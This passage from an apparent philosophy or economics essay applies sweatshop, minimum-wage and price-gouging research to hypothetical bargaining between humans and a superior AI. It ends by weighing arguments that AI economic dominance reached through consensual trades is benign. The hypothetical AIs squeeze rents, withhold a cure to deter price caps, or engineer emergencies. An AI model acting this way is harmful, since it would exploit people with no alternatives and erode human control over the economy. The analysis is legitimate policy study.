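
The cases so far mostly involve people who understand their position. A superior AI might know of better terms that humans could not discover, or could not recognise if they saw them. Ferguson says that lacking certain information can invalidate consent, and mentions a patient who agrees to a medical procedure without hearing about the alternatives. He does not work out how much a trader has to know.

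Whether the town would have accepted the offer if it had known everything is too strict a test. A council that knew the AI would pay up to $1,010 million would probably reject $11 million, but it would probably reject $100 million too. Almost every seller would ask for more if she knew the buyer's reservation price, and we do not usually think this ignorance invalidates ordinary sales.

It is more reasonable to ask what kind of fact the town was missing:

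| What the town does not know | Effect on its consent |
|---|---|
| The AI's highest acceptable rent | Usually none, because bargainers may keep this private |
| That a second AI would pay $600 million | Serious doubt if the first AI hid the bid or was advising the town |
| That the lease lets the AI drain the town's water supply | Probably invalid, because the town did not know what it was giving up |
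| That the AI lied about any of these | Invalid if the truth would have changed the town's decision |

The first row is the hardest to apply to a superior AI. A rule that each side may keep its limits secret is fair partly because neither side knows the other's limits. Two human traders each guess how far the other will go, and both may guess wrongly. If the AI can predict the town's reservation price almost exactly and the town can learn nothing about the AI's, keeping quiet gives the AI a much larger advantage than it gives a human buyer.

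Disclosure would not always help. If the AI revealed that it could pay $1,010 million but would never pay more than $11 million, and the council believed it, the council might still sign, knowing that the terms were unfair but unable to improve them. On Ferguson's account, the council's consent could be valid, and the AI would have cleared itself of wrongdoing by disclosing how little it intended to pay.

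The council might not understand the alternatives even after an honest explanation. An independent adviser, perhaps another AI, could compare the terms for it, as long as the adviser was not a copy of the buyer or otherwise on the buyer's side. Without such an adviser, the council could knowingly accept the risk that it was missing something. Patients do this when they consent to surgery they only partly understand, but they can rely on the surgeon's duty to act in their interests. An AI bargaining for itself would have no such duty, so the town's willingness to sign would be much weaker evidence that it had agreed to give up a fair rent. If the town had not consented to that loss, Ferguson's argument would no longer excuse the AI, even though the town might still do better by signing than by refusing.

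## Sweatshops and the buyer who sets the wage

Suppose the council is about to sign the $11 million lease, and the legislature thinks the terms are unfair. The legislature could ban the lease, set a minimum rent, or let the town decide. Outsiders have faced similar choices for decades over sweatshops, which are factories with low pay, long hours and unsafe conditions. Many are in poor countries and make goods on contract for large foreign companies. Sweatshop workers, like the town, have few other offers and deal with a much stronger buyer.

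### The argument from workers' choices

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, defends sweatshops against interference in six steps:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from very limited options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to those other options.
3. Their preference is strong evidence that taking the job away would harm them.
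4. Their choice is probably autonomous enough that taking the job away would also violate their autonomy.
5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, it is wrong to take the job away.

The argument also covers choices that people make under pressure. Zwolinski imagines a kidnapper who asks his captive which of two meals she wants. If he gives her the other one, he wrongs her again, even though she was never free. Poverty likewise leaves workers with bad options, and outsiders do not help them by removing the best one.

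Zwolinski's conclusion is about what outsiders may do, and leaves open whether the employer acts wrongly. Outsiders may talk workers out of taking a job, or open a better factory and compete for staff. But the conclusion counts against bans, boycotts and any regulation that raises costs enough to eliminate the job. Zwolinski thinks this applies to enforcing existing labour laws too, since a factory that has ignored the minimum wage faces the same new cost when the law is enforced as a factory whose government has just introduced one.

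The argument is strong against a ban but weaker against a minimum wage. A worker who accepts $3 an hour shows only that she prefers the job to her other options, and she might still vote for a law that would get her $6. Such a law could improve her job or eliminate it, depending on how her employer responds.

The third step also depends on sweatshops only adding to people's options. Zwolinski acknowledges that they might remove some, for example by driving out local firms or suppressing unions. In 2000, El Salvador's labour ministry found no union with a collective contract in any of the country's 229 maquila (export assembly) factories, which employed about 85,000 people. Employers responded to attempts to organise with illegal mass firings and blacklists. A worker there might have preferred her job to every other job on offer and still have been worse off than if her employer had obeyed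 the law.

### Respect, pay and lost jobs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the business ethicists Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie see low pay, like dangerous conditions, abuse and broken labour laws, as a symptom of a wider failure to respect workers as persons. Sollars and Englander (2016), in *Sweatshops*, write that Arnold and Bowie also tried to show that employers could afford a living wage. Arnold and Laura Hartman later described a living wage as enough pay for a 48-hour week to cover food and other basic needs.

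Zwolinski objects that companies can avoid the duty by hiring nobody, an objection that Faraci's duty of fairness also faced. This objection matters most when respecting workers is expensive. A factory can stop its managers from beating workers at almost no cost, but doubling everyone's pay might ruin it.

*The Ethical and Economic Case Against Sweatshop Labor* (Powell and Zwolinski, 2012) extended the warning about lost jobs. Coakley and Kates replied in 2013 that regulation might destroy some sweatshop jobs without harming workers overall, because those who keep their jobs may gain more than the others lose. They expected this outcome where owners and customers are much richer than workers, and where wages are a small part of the product's price. If $2 of the price of a $95 pair of running shoes goes to wages, doubling those wages raises the price by only about 2%, which customers will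 hardly notice. Workers would also spend their extra pay locally, which could create other jobs.

In *Sweatshop Regulation* (2016), Powell objects that employers can cut jobs even if customers buy as many shoes as before, by using more machines, hiring more productive workers in a rich country, or moving to another poor one. Because orders and capital cross borders easily but workers do not, Powell expects workers to bear most of the cost. He also expects long-run losses, because factories bring investment and skills that raise future wages.

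Sollars and Englander support Powell with a survey of fifteen studies of minimum wages in developing countries. Twelve found job losses for at least some groups, and three found no clear effect. The evidence is less uniform than this count suggests, because one of the twelve found losses in Colombia but not in Mexico, and another found that women's employment rose. The studies show that job losses are a serious risk, but not that every minimum wage will cause them.

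### When a wage floor helps

Wertheimer's strategic argument explains why the same law can help one worker and hurt another. In the earlier example, the worker's labour is worth $10 an hour to her employer, and she needs $2 to live and earns $3. Suppose the government sets a minimum wage of $6.

If there is only one employer and it cannot find cheaper labour, the job survives. The employer had been paying $3 an hour only because it could. At the higher wage it still makes $4 an hour, whereas closing would earn it nothing.

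Now suppose the employer competes with many other factories for customers, and competition has pushed prices down until an hour of her work brings in only $3. With a wage floor of $6, the employer would lose $3 an hour, so it would close the factory and she would lose her job.

If several employers instead competed for her work and each valued it at $10, they would bid her wage up to about $10, and a wage floor of $6 would have no effect.

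| Situation | Value of an hour's work to the employer | Wage without a floor | Result of a $6 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer with no cheaper option | $10 | $3 | She earns $6 |
| Many employers competing for customers | $3 | $3 | She loses the job |
| Many employers competing for workers | $10 | $10 | No change |

A legislature may not know which of the first two situations it faces, and an employer with a large margin has a strong incentive to claim it can't afford higher wages. If the worker could earn $2 an hour elsewhere, the floor would raise her pay by $3 in the first situation and lower it by $1 in the second. It would then raise her expected pay if the first situation had more than a 25% chance of being the real one. If she had no other way to earn anything, she would lose the full $3 in the second situation, and that threshold would rise to 50%. If she would starve without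 the job, the chance would have to be higher still to justify the risk.

It also matters whose profit margin we measure. A factory may make almost nothing on each shoe while the brand that buys from it makes a great deal. A wage floor will close the factory if the brand moves its orders elsewhere, but the jobs can survive if the brand pays the factory more.

### Campaigns and minimum wages in Indonesia

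In the 1990s, the Indonesian government tried to raise pay by increasing the minimum wage, which more than doubled in real terms between 1989 and 1996. Activists also sought higher pay by campaigning against conditions at factories that supplied Nike, Reebok and Adidas.

*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) estimates the effect of anti-sweatshop campaigns by comparing wage growth before and after the campaigns began, at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that activists targeted. Real wages at these firms rose sharply. Profits and investment fell, and small plants became more likely to close, but the study found no significant effect on employment. Their 2004 working paper adds that growth at the surviving plants made up for the jobs lost in closures. *Improving the conditions of workers* (2006), also by Harrison and Scorse,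 estimates the campaigns' contribution to real wages at about 20%.

The minimum wage did reduce employment, though estimates vary widely. Powell cites a 35% fall in footwear and clothing employment from the 2010 paper, while the 2006 article reports a loss of up to 10 percentage points of unskilled employment. Powell calculates that doubling the minimum wage raised pay by about 67.5% for the 65% of workers who kept their jobs. If 100 workers had earned $1 each, the remaining 65 would together earn about $109, so total pay would rise by 9% even if the other 35 earned nothing. With the same pay rise and only 10 jobs lost, the total would be about $151.

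Powell is right that a higher total does not settle the matter. The 35 people who lost their jobs may have suffered more than the others gained, and by looking for work elsewhere they may have lowered other people's wages. The estimate also leaves out jobs at firms that closed or never came to Indonesia.

The strategic argument plausibly explains why the campaigns led to fewer job losses than the minimum wage did. Activists pressured suppliers to famous brands, which had money to spare and a reputation to protect, whereas the minimum wage applied to every employer, including those with no margin. Harrison and Scorse's finding about small plants fits this explanation, since small plants may have had the least to spare. But Harrison and Scorse did not measure how much power each employer had over its workers.

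In a more recent case, the buyer could move work to where wages were lower. Indonesia's minimum wage varies by region. ProPublica (2026) investigated Nike's suppliers there, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives some of the figures. Since 2015, these suppliers have cut about 36,000 jobs where the minimum is typically around $300 a month and added nearly 112,000 where it is typically about $165. Cheaper land or other costs may explain part of the shift. It helped people who found work in the poorer areas and hurt those near Jakarta who lost it. Wenner and Gray note that Wertheimer called such losses diversion effects, because higher standards divert trade away from the people they are meant to protect.

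### Safety committees in Bangladesh

Zwolinski's warning covers safety rules as well as wages, because both raise the cost of hiring. A large experiment in Bangladesh suggests that some safety rules cost very little.

After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, reports that only 20% of the factories in one experiment had complied by mid-2016. For that experiment, published as *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with an alliance of North American clothing buyers, including Walmart and Target, that had decided to enforce the rule on its suppliers. Enforcement began at randomly varied times across the 84 factories, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. According to Columbia Business School,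 enforcement made the factories safer with no detectable loss of efficiency.

Factories have a reason to exaggerate their compliance. Boudreau notes that this would bias the results only if enforcement changed how truthfully factories reported, which is possible when their largest customers are watching. A committee is also much cheaper than a large pay rise, so the result cannot show that factories could afford a living wage.

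In this experiment, the strong buyers enforced the standards. Suppliers had ignored the state for years, but they had to respond to the companies that placed their orders. A superior AI could have at least as much influence over its suppliers, so persuading or requiring it to enforce standards might work better than inspecting each supplier. However, this would not change the terms the AI set for itself.

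### Removing the need to accept

Wood proposed redistribution as an alternative to interfering with a deal. Suppose the worker receives an income that covers her basic needs whether or not she works, and will now take the job only if it pays at least $6 an hour. The table compares this with a $6 wage floor, assuming that she would earn nothing without the job.

| Policy | If her work is worth $10 an hour | If her work is worth $3 an hour |
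|---|---|---|
| None | Works for $3 | Works for $3 |
| $6 floor | Works for $6 | No job and no income |
| Income that covers her needs | Works for $6 and keeps the income | No job but keeps the income |

Redistribution does as well as the wage floor when the employer has a margin and much better when it does not, and it works without our having to guess which is true. But the $6 is an assumption. Someone whose needs are covered can refuse a bad job, but she may also accept low pay for a pleasant one. Somebody must also pay for the income. Barnes (2017), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, argues that even if sweatshop deals are permissible, there is still a duty to address the conditions that make such exploitation possible.

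A trial in Ethiopia tested both a factory job and a version of redistribution. J-PAL's *Comparing the Impacts of Industrial Jobs and Self-Employment in Ethiopia* describes how researchers randomly divided 947 applicants for low-skilled jobs at five firms into three groups: 304 received a job offer, 285 received about $300 and some business training, and 358 received neither. The firms made shoes, clothes and drinks or grew flowers and vegetables. Most applicants were unemployed women in their early twenties. The jobs typically paid $1 to $1.50 a day and took 45 to 50 hours a week.

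| | Job offer | Cash and training |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings after one year, compared with neither | No increase | About 33% higher |
| Health | Risk of a serious problem rose by 1 percentage point per month of industrial work | No such harm |
| Earnings after five years, compared with neither | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Nearly a third of those who received a job offer had quit within a month, and 77% had quit within a year. Blattman and Dercon (2018), in *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, found that applicants largely used factory work to cope with setbacks. The results suggest that Zwolinski's second step can be true while his third is weak, because people wanted these jobs when they applied, but on average an offer left them no richer after a year. The results do not show that closing the factories would be harmless,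 because the comparison group could still look for factory work, and a job that people use in an emergency may be worth most to them when they have nothing else. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, mention another Ethiopian experiment, with different firms and applicants, in which factory jobs raised earnings in the short run.

The high quit rate also affects the strategic argument, because employers whose workers leave within months do not have the power over them assumed in the single-employer example. A high wage floor might therefore have eliminated jobs at these firms.

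At first, the cash grants worked much as Wood's argument would predict. *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (Blattman and Dercon 2016) reports that the programme halved people's likelihood of taking an industrial job in future. The grants were $300, roughly a year's income, but many recipients gave up their businesses, and after five years Blattman and colleagues could generally rule out more than a very small lasting gain in income or employment. The harm to health from factory work had also disappeared. To protect people from a strong buyer, redistribution probably has to continue for as long as the buyer remains strong.

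### A buyer with machines

An AI that buys human labour could meet the conditions that Coakley and Kates thought favoured regulation. It would be far richer than its workers, and their wages would be a tiny part of its costs. But Powell's point about substitutes would still apply. A wage floor could end the workers' jobs because, as in Restrepo's model, the AI will not pay a person more than a machine would cost.

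Suppose again that an AI is the only employer, and that it pays a person $3 for an hour of work that is worth $10 to it.

| Cost of a machine to do the same work | Most the AI would pay her | Result of a $6 floor |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | $10 | She earns $6 |
| $8 | $8 | She earns $6 |
| $4 | $4 | She loses the job |
| $2 | $2 | She has already lost a job paying $3 |

If machine costs halved every year, the AI would move down one row each year. The floor would double her pay for two years and then end her job. Without the floor, she would keep the job for one more year. A legislature could lower the floor as machines became cheaper, but by the fourth year the AI would not employ her at any wage above the $2 she needs to live on.

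Powell's argument about long-run growth applies less well to trade with AIs. Factory work can lead to better jobs as a country grows richer and workers learn skills, though the Ethiopian follow-up found no sign of this after five years. Where AIs can already do every better job more cheaply, a worker's first job may not lead to a second, so losing it costs the worker less in future wages.

Consumer campaigns may not work against an AI buyer either. Nike's customers could embarrass it because they cared how their shoes were made. An AI that sold mainly to other AIs might have no customers who cared, so a campaign might work only if the AI also wanted human customers or needed permits from human governments.

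### Bargaining as a bloc

Workers can also raise their pay by refusing together to work for less, but this is difficult because each gains by accepting lower pay while the others refuse. *Sweatshop Regulation and Workers' Choices* describes the argument that regulation can be justified when workers lack acceptable alternatives and cannot coordinate to get better conditions for everyone. A wage floor then enforces the minimum that workers would have set together.

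Acting together also helps workers against a buyer with machines, for a while. Suppose an AI employs a million people at $3 an hour for work worth $10. It has enough spare machines to replace 10,000 of them, at $4 an hour each, and would need a year to build the rest. If one worker demands $6, the AI replaces her. If they all do, it can replace only 1% of them. It pays the others $6 because it still makes $4 an hour from each of them and would make nothing if they went on strike. But people now cost more than machines, which they didn't at $3, so the AI has a reason to build the other 990,000. After a year, the workers can keep their jobs only by accepting $4 or less. Bargaining as a bloc has won them $3 more an hour for a year, and at most $1 more than before after that.

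People who own land or energy are in a stronger position, because an AI cannot copy a site as it can copy a worker. Its next-best option still limits what it will pay. If the town's site is worth $1,010 million a year to the AI, and a floating platform would make it $600 million a year after all costs, it would pay at most $410 million a year for the site. It would still rent the site if the minimum rent were $100 million, but at $510 million it would use the platform instead.

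Landowners also have trouble keeping to a shared price. Suppose ten towns have equivalent sites and the AI needs only one. The towns agree to charge $100 million and split the $90 million gain, $9 million each. The AI then secretly offers one town $60 million. That town has a strong reason to accept, because it would gain $50 million for itself. A legal minimum of $100 million in all ten towns would remove the temptation. If the minimum covered only five, the AI would go to one of the other five, much as Nike's suppliers expanded where wages were lower.

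Where the minimum applies therefore matters as much as its level. A national law would protect the ten towns only if the AI could not find a similar site abroad. An international agreement would be harder to reach, because the country that stayed out would get the lease.

The strongest human bloc would combine workers with the owners of land and energy, since the AI needs sites and electricity for the machines that would replace the workers. But landowners would have to give up some of their gains to protect people with nothing left to sell, and they might prefer to deal separately with the AI. A state can prevent this by taxing the rents and paying everyone an income, as long as it can still make the AI and the landowners pay.

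## Price gouging and the seller of scarce goods

The town and the sweatshop worker sell to a stronger buyer. People would also buy from superior AI, which might be the only seller of some medicines and designs. The closest familiar case is price gouging. *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (Zwolinski, 2008) defines this as raising the price of necessary goods sharply after an emergency, by more than costs have risen. Thirty-six US states ban it during disasters, according to The Conversation's *In Texas, price gouging during disasters is illegal* (2021).

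### Locke's corn and anchor

Locke's cases of the corn and the anchor come from a short manuscript, *Venditio*, which Guzmán and Munger (2013) go through case by case in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*. In the corn case, a merchant in Danzig sends out two ships of corn. One lands at Ostend, where corn sells for 5 shillings a bushel. The other lands twenty miles away at Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine, and its corn sells for 20 shillings a bushel.

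Locke thought this was fair as long as the merchant charged everyone in Dunkirk the same. If the merchant charged less, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at 20 shillings, so hungry people would gain nothing. Merchants would also soon give up trading if they could not make up for losses in some ports by charging high prices in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further condition, that buyers can afford the price.

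In the other case, a ship that has lost its anchors in a storm meets one with an anchor to spare. In the encyclopedia's account, the fair price was the usual £100, not £5,000. But Guzmán and Munger quote a passage in which Locke says the price in port is irrelevant to the fair price at sea. The seller should estimate the risk of sailing without his spare anchor, given the season and the length of his voyage, and charge what he would charge a buyer who was not in distress. If that came to £300, £300 would be fair.

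Either way, £5,000 is far too much. Desperation raises the price in both cases, but in Dunkirk many buyers compete for a limited amount of corn, while at sea a single captain has nowhere else to go. A high price also brings more corn to Dunkirk, but it won't bring the captain a second anchor in time. If the anchor's seller charged less, the captain would benefit, not a speculator.

Guzmán and Munger think Locke's rule for the anchor is too strict for ordinary bargaining, because it gives the buyer the whole surplus. They suggest that the highest fair price falls as the buyer becomes more desperate, until it is only enough to compensate the seller.

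### Zwolinski's defence of high prices

In September 1996, Hurricane Fran cut power to more than a million people around Raleigh, North Carolina. *Crisis Prices* (Finestone and Kingston 2022) describes how four young men from Goldsboro, an hour away, bought 1,000 bags of ice at $1.70 each, rented two freezer trucks and sold the ice in Raleigh for more than $8 a bag. The police confiscated the ice and fined them.

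Zwolinski would have let them sell the ice, for two reasons. First, high prices send goods to those who value them most. At $8 a bag, most people will not buy ice to cool their drinks, which leaves more for those who need to keep insulin or breast milk cold. Second, high prices increase supply by giving other people a reason to bring ice and local shops a reason to stay open in dangerous conditions.

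North Carolina's law banned "unreasonably excessive" prices, which in practice usually meant increases of more than 5%. If a bag of ice normally cost $1.70 in Raleigh too, a 5% increase would have earned the men 8.5 cents a bag, or $85 for the whole load, before they paid for the trucks, and they probably would not have made the trip for that.

Zwolinski accepts that the best policy would be a cap just high enough to attract the supply people need, but doubts that any legislator could work out that price. He also accepts that markets are inappropriate in some emergencies. If a boat captain demands $1 million to save a drowning person, no rival is likely to arrive to offer a lower price. His defence of price gouging therefore depends on competition between sellers, and an AI that is the only source of a medicine would have no competitors.

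### Ability to pay and the duty to rescue

According to the blog post *Price Gouging*, Snyder grants that high prices ration goods and make markets more efficient, but he objects that ability to pay is not the same as need. Suppose one bag of ice is left. A diabetic with $5 needs it to keep her insulin cold, and a rich household would pay $20 to chill its wine. The household gets the bag, although the diabetic needs it far more.

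In *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, Kominers and Dworczak (2025) define price gouging as occurring in a competitive market when lowering the price below the market-clearing level would increase total welfare. This can happen when buyers have unequal incomes, even if no seller has market power.

A price cap alone would not get the ice to the diabetic, because the ice would go to whoever reached the shop first. Snyder therefore suggests combining caps with limits on how much each person can buy, or having an authority distribute goods by need or by lottery. Defenders of high prices reply that the government could instead give poor people money to buy ice at the market price. That would meet Snyder's objection without discouraging supply, but the money would have to arrive within hours of the storm. Snyder's objection is a good one against the claim that prices send goods where they matter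 most, but it does not answer the claim that high prices increase supply, because rationing only distributes the ice that sellers have already brought.

Brake (2020), in *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue*, argues that gouging is wrong even if it is not exploitative or unequal, because people must help others in danger when they can do so with little sacrifice. In The Conversation, Brake applies this to a case like that of the desert hiker, where a stranger who asks more for his spare water than she can pay fails to save someone he could easily have saved. Sellers do not have to give everything away, because they and their employees also need to live.

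US law does not generally require people to rescue each other. Brake argues that it may still require sellers not to gouge, because everyone benefits from living in a society that protects people in an emergency. Society gives part of that job to firefighters and paramedics, and it can give part to companies that sell food, water or heating when the lack of these puts people in danger.

The argument is clearest when the seller already has the goods. But the men from Goldsboro had no ice to spare until they decided to make the trip, and driving two trucks into a disaster area is not an easy rescue.

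### Snow shovels and petrol

Most people dislike price gouging. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed people by telephone in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. They asked one group about a store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of the 107 respondents thought this was unfair. But 79% of another group accepted a grocer raising the price of a lettuce by 30 cents when the wholesale price had risen by the same amount.

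Snyder's concern for the poor does not explain these answers, since three-quarters of respondents also thought it acceptable for a landlord to pass on higher costs to a tenant on a fixed income who would then have to move. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and firms to their usual profit. They add that the usual price is what people regard as normal, which need not be just, and that people can get used to terms they first thought unfair.

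Beatty, Lade and Shimshack (2020), in *Hurricanes and Gasoline Price Gouging*, studied how often gouging happens. They compared daily prices at about 11,600 petrol stations in Florida and Louisiana before and after 14 hurricanes made landfall nearby during the 2004 to 2008 hurricane seasons. Retail and wholesale prices rose by 7 to 11 cents a gallon between 4 and 14 days after landfall. But after accounting for the stations' costs, the study found that their margins fell by about 3 cents.

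Petrol did become harder to find. On the day of landfall, the number of stations in the area reporting any sales fell by about 40%. After controlling for traffic, power cuts and weather, the fall was still about 25%, and numbers stayed below normal for 6 to 10 days. Beatty and colleagues say this is consistent with the shortages that economic theory predicts when something holds prices down.

The study does not show that the law was responsible, because both states had laws against gouging and there were no stations without one to compare. The data came from company fuel cards, so a station also dropped out of the figures if it was open but no card user stopped there. Wright, Placid and Allen found in *Price Gouging in a Hurricane* that in 2017 petrol prices in Florida and Georgia rose and then levelled off well before Hurricane Irma triggered the states' gouging laws, and concluded that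 the laws made little difference.

Stations may also have kept prices down to avoid angering regular customers. An AI with no competitors would have less reason to worry about that, because its customers could not go elsewhere.

Prices rose much further in the COVID-19 pandemic. Finestone and Kingston report that in April 2020, US prices for N95 masks had risen by an average of 6,000%. One American, Matt Colvin, bought 17,000 bottles of hand sanitiser to resell online at a large markup, but sold only 300 before websites began to restrict such sales. Colvin might have moved sanitiser to people who wanted it more, but he did not increase the total supply.

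Finestone and Kingston argue that in a global crisis, high prices are useful mainly as an incentive to produce more, because there is no unaffected region with a surplus to send. They do not measure the effects of price controls during the pandemic, and say the question needs further empirical study. The hurricane evidence does not answer it either, because petrol stations had competitors and could not make more petrol by charging more.

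### When copies cost almost nothing

Suppose a superior AI discovers a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill a million people. Nobody else could have found it, but once the AI supplies the design, hospitals can make doses for almost nothing. Of the million patients, 100,000 can pay up to $10,000 each and the other 900,000 up to $500 each. The discovery cost the AI $200 million.

| Price per patient | Patients treated | AI's revenue | AI's profit after the cost of discovery |
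|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $1,000 million | $800 million |
| $500 | 1,000,000 | $500 million | $300 million |
| $200 | 1,000,000 | $200 million | $0 |
| $100 | 1,000,000 | $100 million | −$100 million |

If the AI has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most money at $10,000, and 900,000 people die. In Raleigh, ice used to cool drinks could not also keep insulin cold, but treating one patient with the AI's medicine leaves no less for anyone else. The first part of Zwolinski's defence therefore fails, because the high price excludes people without saving any medicine for those who need it more.

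The argument that high prices ration scarce goods would still have some force if something else were scarce. Hospitals might be short of an ingredient at first, or the AI might have to use scarce computer chips to design a separate treatment for each patient. An antibiotic's effectiveness is also scarce, though less obviously, because bacteria become resistant as more people use the drug. A high price would ration these things, though Snyder could still object that it rationed them by wealth.

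The cure also falls between Locke's two cases. It has many buyers, like the corn, but only one seller, like the anchor. Under his rule for the anchor, the fair price depends on what the seller loses by giving it up. An AI loses nothing by providing a copy of the cure, so the fair price would be close to zero. An article from the Independent Institute attributes a similar view to Aquinas, who thought it wrong to charge a desperate buyer more for something the seller could easily spare. But the anchor was already on board, whereas the cure had to be found through research, which a price near zero would not fund.

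Brake's argument is stronger here than it was for the ice. The AI can save the 900,000 poorer patients at almost no cost, because it was never going to get $10,000 from any of them. It loses money only if lowering the price for them also lowers it for patients who can pay more.

### Paying for discovery

High prices in Raleigh could attract any seller with a truck. If nobody can match the AI, a high price for its cure attracts no rivals, and hospitals need no extra incentive to copy the cure because copies cost almost nothing. The high price can then increase only the supply of new discoveries.

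In the example, $200 a patient pays for the successful search. Anything above that is profit on this cure, which the AI might or might not spend on more research, but the price also has to cover failed searches. If each search costs $200 million and only one in five succeeds, each successful cure has to bring in $1 billion. If everyone is charged the same price, only a price of $10,000 raises that much. A cap of $500 would then save 900,000 people now, but the AI would have no financial reason to look for the next cure.

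Charging patients different prices would avoid this choice. If the richer patients paid $9,100 and the others paid $100, the AI would get its $1 billion and everyone would be treated. Locke would have objected, because he thought charging the rich more than the poor was unjust to the rich. He also pointed out that a poor person who bought cheap corn could resell it. Resale would be a problem for ordinary pills too, but not for a treatment designed for one patient's genes.

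The AI could also take more than it needed by charging patients different prices. If it charged some patients $10,000 and others $500, it would treat everyone and collect $1,450 million, leaving each patient with almost none of the surplus. Governments could instead pay the AI $1,000 million for the design and give the cure away. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and no one would be priced out.

The case for a high price may weaken as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI's discoveries became 100 times cheaper to make, a cure would need to bring in only $10 million, or $10 a patient, but the richer patients would still pay $10,000 to stay alive. Popular ideas of fairness might not bring the price down, because Kahneman and colleagues found that people think it fair for a firm to keep its prices the same when its costs fall. A new cure also has no usual price for comparison, and if the AI charged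 $10,000 for long enough, that might come to seem normal.

### If the AI can stop selling

A price cap, like a wage floor, works better against a party with no competitors. Finestone and Kingston note that a cap can even increase supply, because a sole seller no longer gains by selling less at a higher price. In the example, a $500 cap raises the number of patients treated from 100,000 to a million and still leaves the AI a $300 million profit if it has no failed searches to pay for.

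The law could do something similar for rescues. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, argues that when bad weather puts a ship in danger, courts should be able to void the rescue contract if the price is excessive. Ships would still have a reason to rescue each other, but no reason to charge an excessive price. Shavell thinks voiding contracts altogether tends to work better when someone has engineered the emergency. An AI that had helped spread a disease to sell the cure would be an extreme example.

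A cap works only if the AI keeps selling. Once it has discovered the cure, it has spent the $200 million whether or not it sells. Any price above the cost of making a copy earns it more than refusing to sell, so an AI interested only in revenue from this cure would accept even a cap of $100.

The AI might still refuse to sell, to discourage other governments from capping the price. Suppose the patients live in ten similar countries, and one of them caps the price at $500. The AI's revenue there falls from $100 million to $50 million. If the other nine followed, it would lose another $450 million. Refusing to sell in the first country would cost the AI the remaining $50 million, but it would still come out ahead if this reduced the chance of the others following by more than about 11 percentage points. Patients in the first country would then die because the AI was protecting its $10,000 price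 elsewhere.

If all ten countries set the cap together, refusing would cost the AI $500 million, and there would be no other country to deter from setting one. Acting together therefore strengthens the countries' bargaining position, but it does not make the two sides equal. The AI might still refuse to get a higher cap, and if it had plenty of other income, it could wait for years, while its patients might have only months.

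Withholding the cure would also breach Brake's duty of easy rescue, but this may not persuade an AI that does not care about its duties.

Governments would have more power if they could make the cure themselves. If the AI stopped selling, a government could let other manufacturers copy the cure, provided their chemists could work out what was in it. It could also require the AI to deposit the full design with a public authority before selling the first dose. This would not help with treatments the AI had to design separately for each patient, since no single design would cover them all.

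Letting others copy a known medicine also would not help with cures the AI had not yet discovered, because the government can't copy the AI's ability to find them. If low prices led the AI to stop looking, people could not easily tell whether it had stopped or had tried and failed. A government that relied on such an AI would have good reason to set the price cap well above its best estimate of the cost of discovery, or to promise a large payment for each new cure. In the example, the cap could be two and a half times the cost of discovery per patient and everyone could still afford the medicine.

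## Whether mutual gain makes AI economic dominance benign

Minimum rents and price caps change the terms of particular deals. Suppose that governments used them well, and that AIs came to own nearly everything anyway, through trades that people were glad to make. It might seem that nobody could complain about such an economy. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Each trade between a human and an AI is lawful, and both sides consent to it.
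2. Each trade leaves its human party better off than no deal would.
3. Therefore, all the trades together leave humans better off.
4. An economy that humans and AIs reach in this way is benign, even if AIs dominate it.

### A small share of a huge economy

The argument can succeed even if humans keep only a tiny share of the economy. If AIs made the world economy 10,000 times as large as today's and humans received 0.1% of it, human income would be ten times what it is today.

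The human share of wealth could become very small without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose humans and AIs start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 15%. After 76 years, humans own 0.1% of the total but are about 41 times richer than when they started.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, defends this kind of future. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes, including one in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living. He has since argued that humans could lose their dominance peacefully, with AIs obeying the law and leaving people's property alone, and that this need not be bad.

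Barnett compares humans to the landed aristocrats who dominated Europe before the industrial revolution. As a class they lost most of their influence, but many of them prospered, because the new wealth mostly did not come at their expense. So a group can decline in relative terms while its members do well. But an aristocrat who lost his estate could still get a job, since he was about as capable as the people overtaking his class. Humans who lost their property to superior AIs might have no other means of support. Barnett suggests that people could keep up by upgrading their minds or moving them onto computers, but nobody yet knows how to do either.

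Barnett also argues that AIs with rich preferences may deserve a say in shaping the future, as children do when they grow up. If so, an economy dominated by AIs could be good overall even if humans did badly. The argument about mutual gain is different because it is meant to reassure humans about their own prospects.

People with ten times today's income might also be unable to buy ten times as much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold but energy production grows only 100-fold, and AIs spend 5% of their income on energy. People would then have to spend about half their income to use as much energy as they do now. They would still have five times today's income for everything else, so the argument holds in this case.

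Land is a harder case because its supply barely grows. If land earned 5% of all income and people still owned all of it, they would receive at least 5% of world income, or 500 times today's total. A human share of 0.1% therefore means people have sold at least 98% of the land. They may have been paid well for it, but they would depend on AIs for somewhere to live and grow food. Even if they spent their whole income on rent, they could afford only a few per cent of the land.

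### Four meanings of "benign"

Calling an AI-dominated economy benign could mean at least four things. Each of them can fail even though every deal is lawful.

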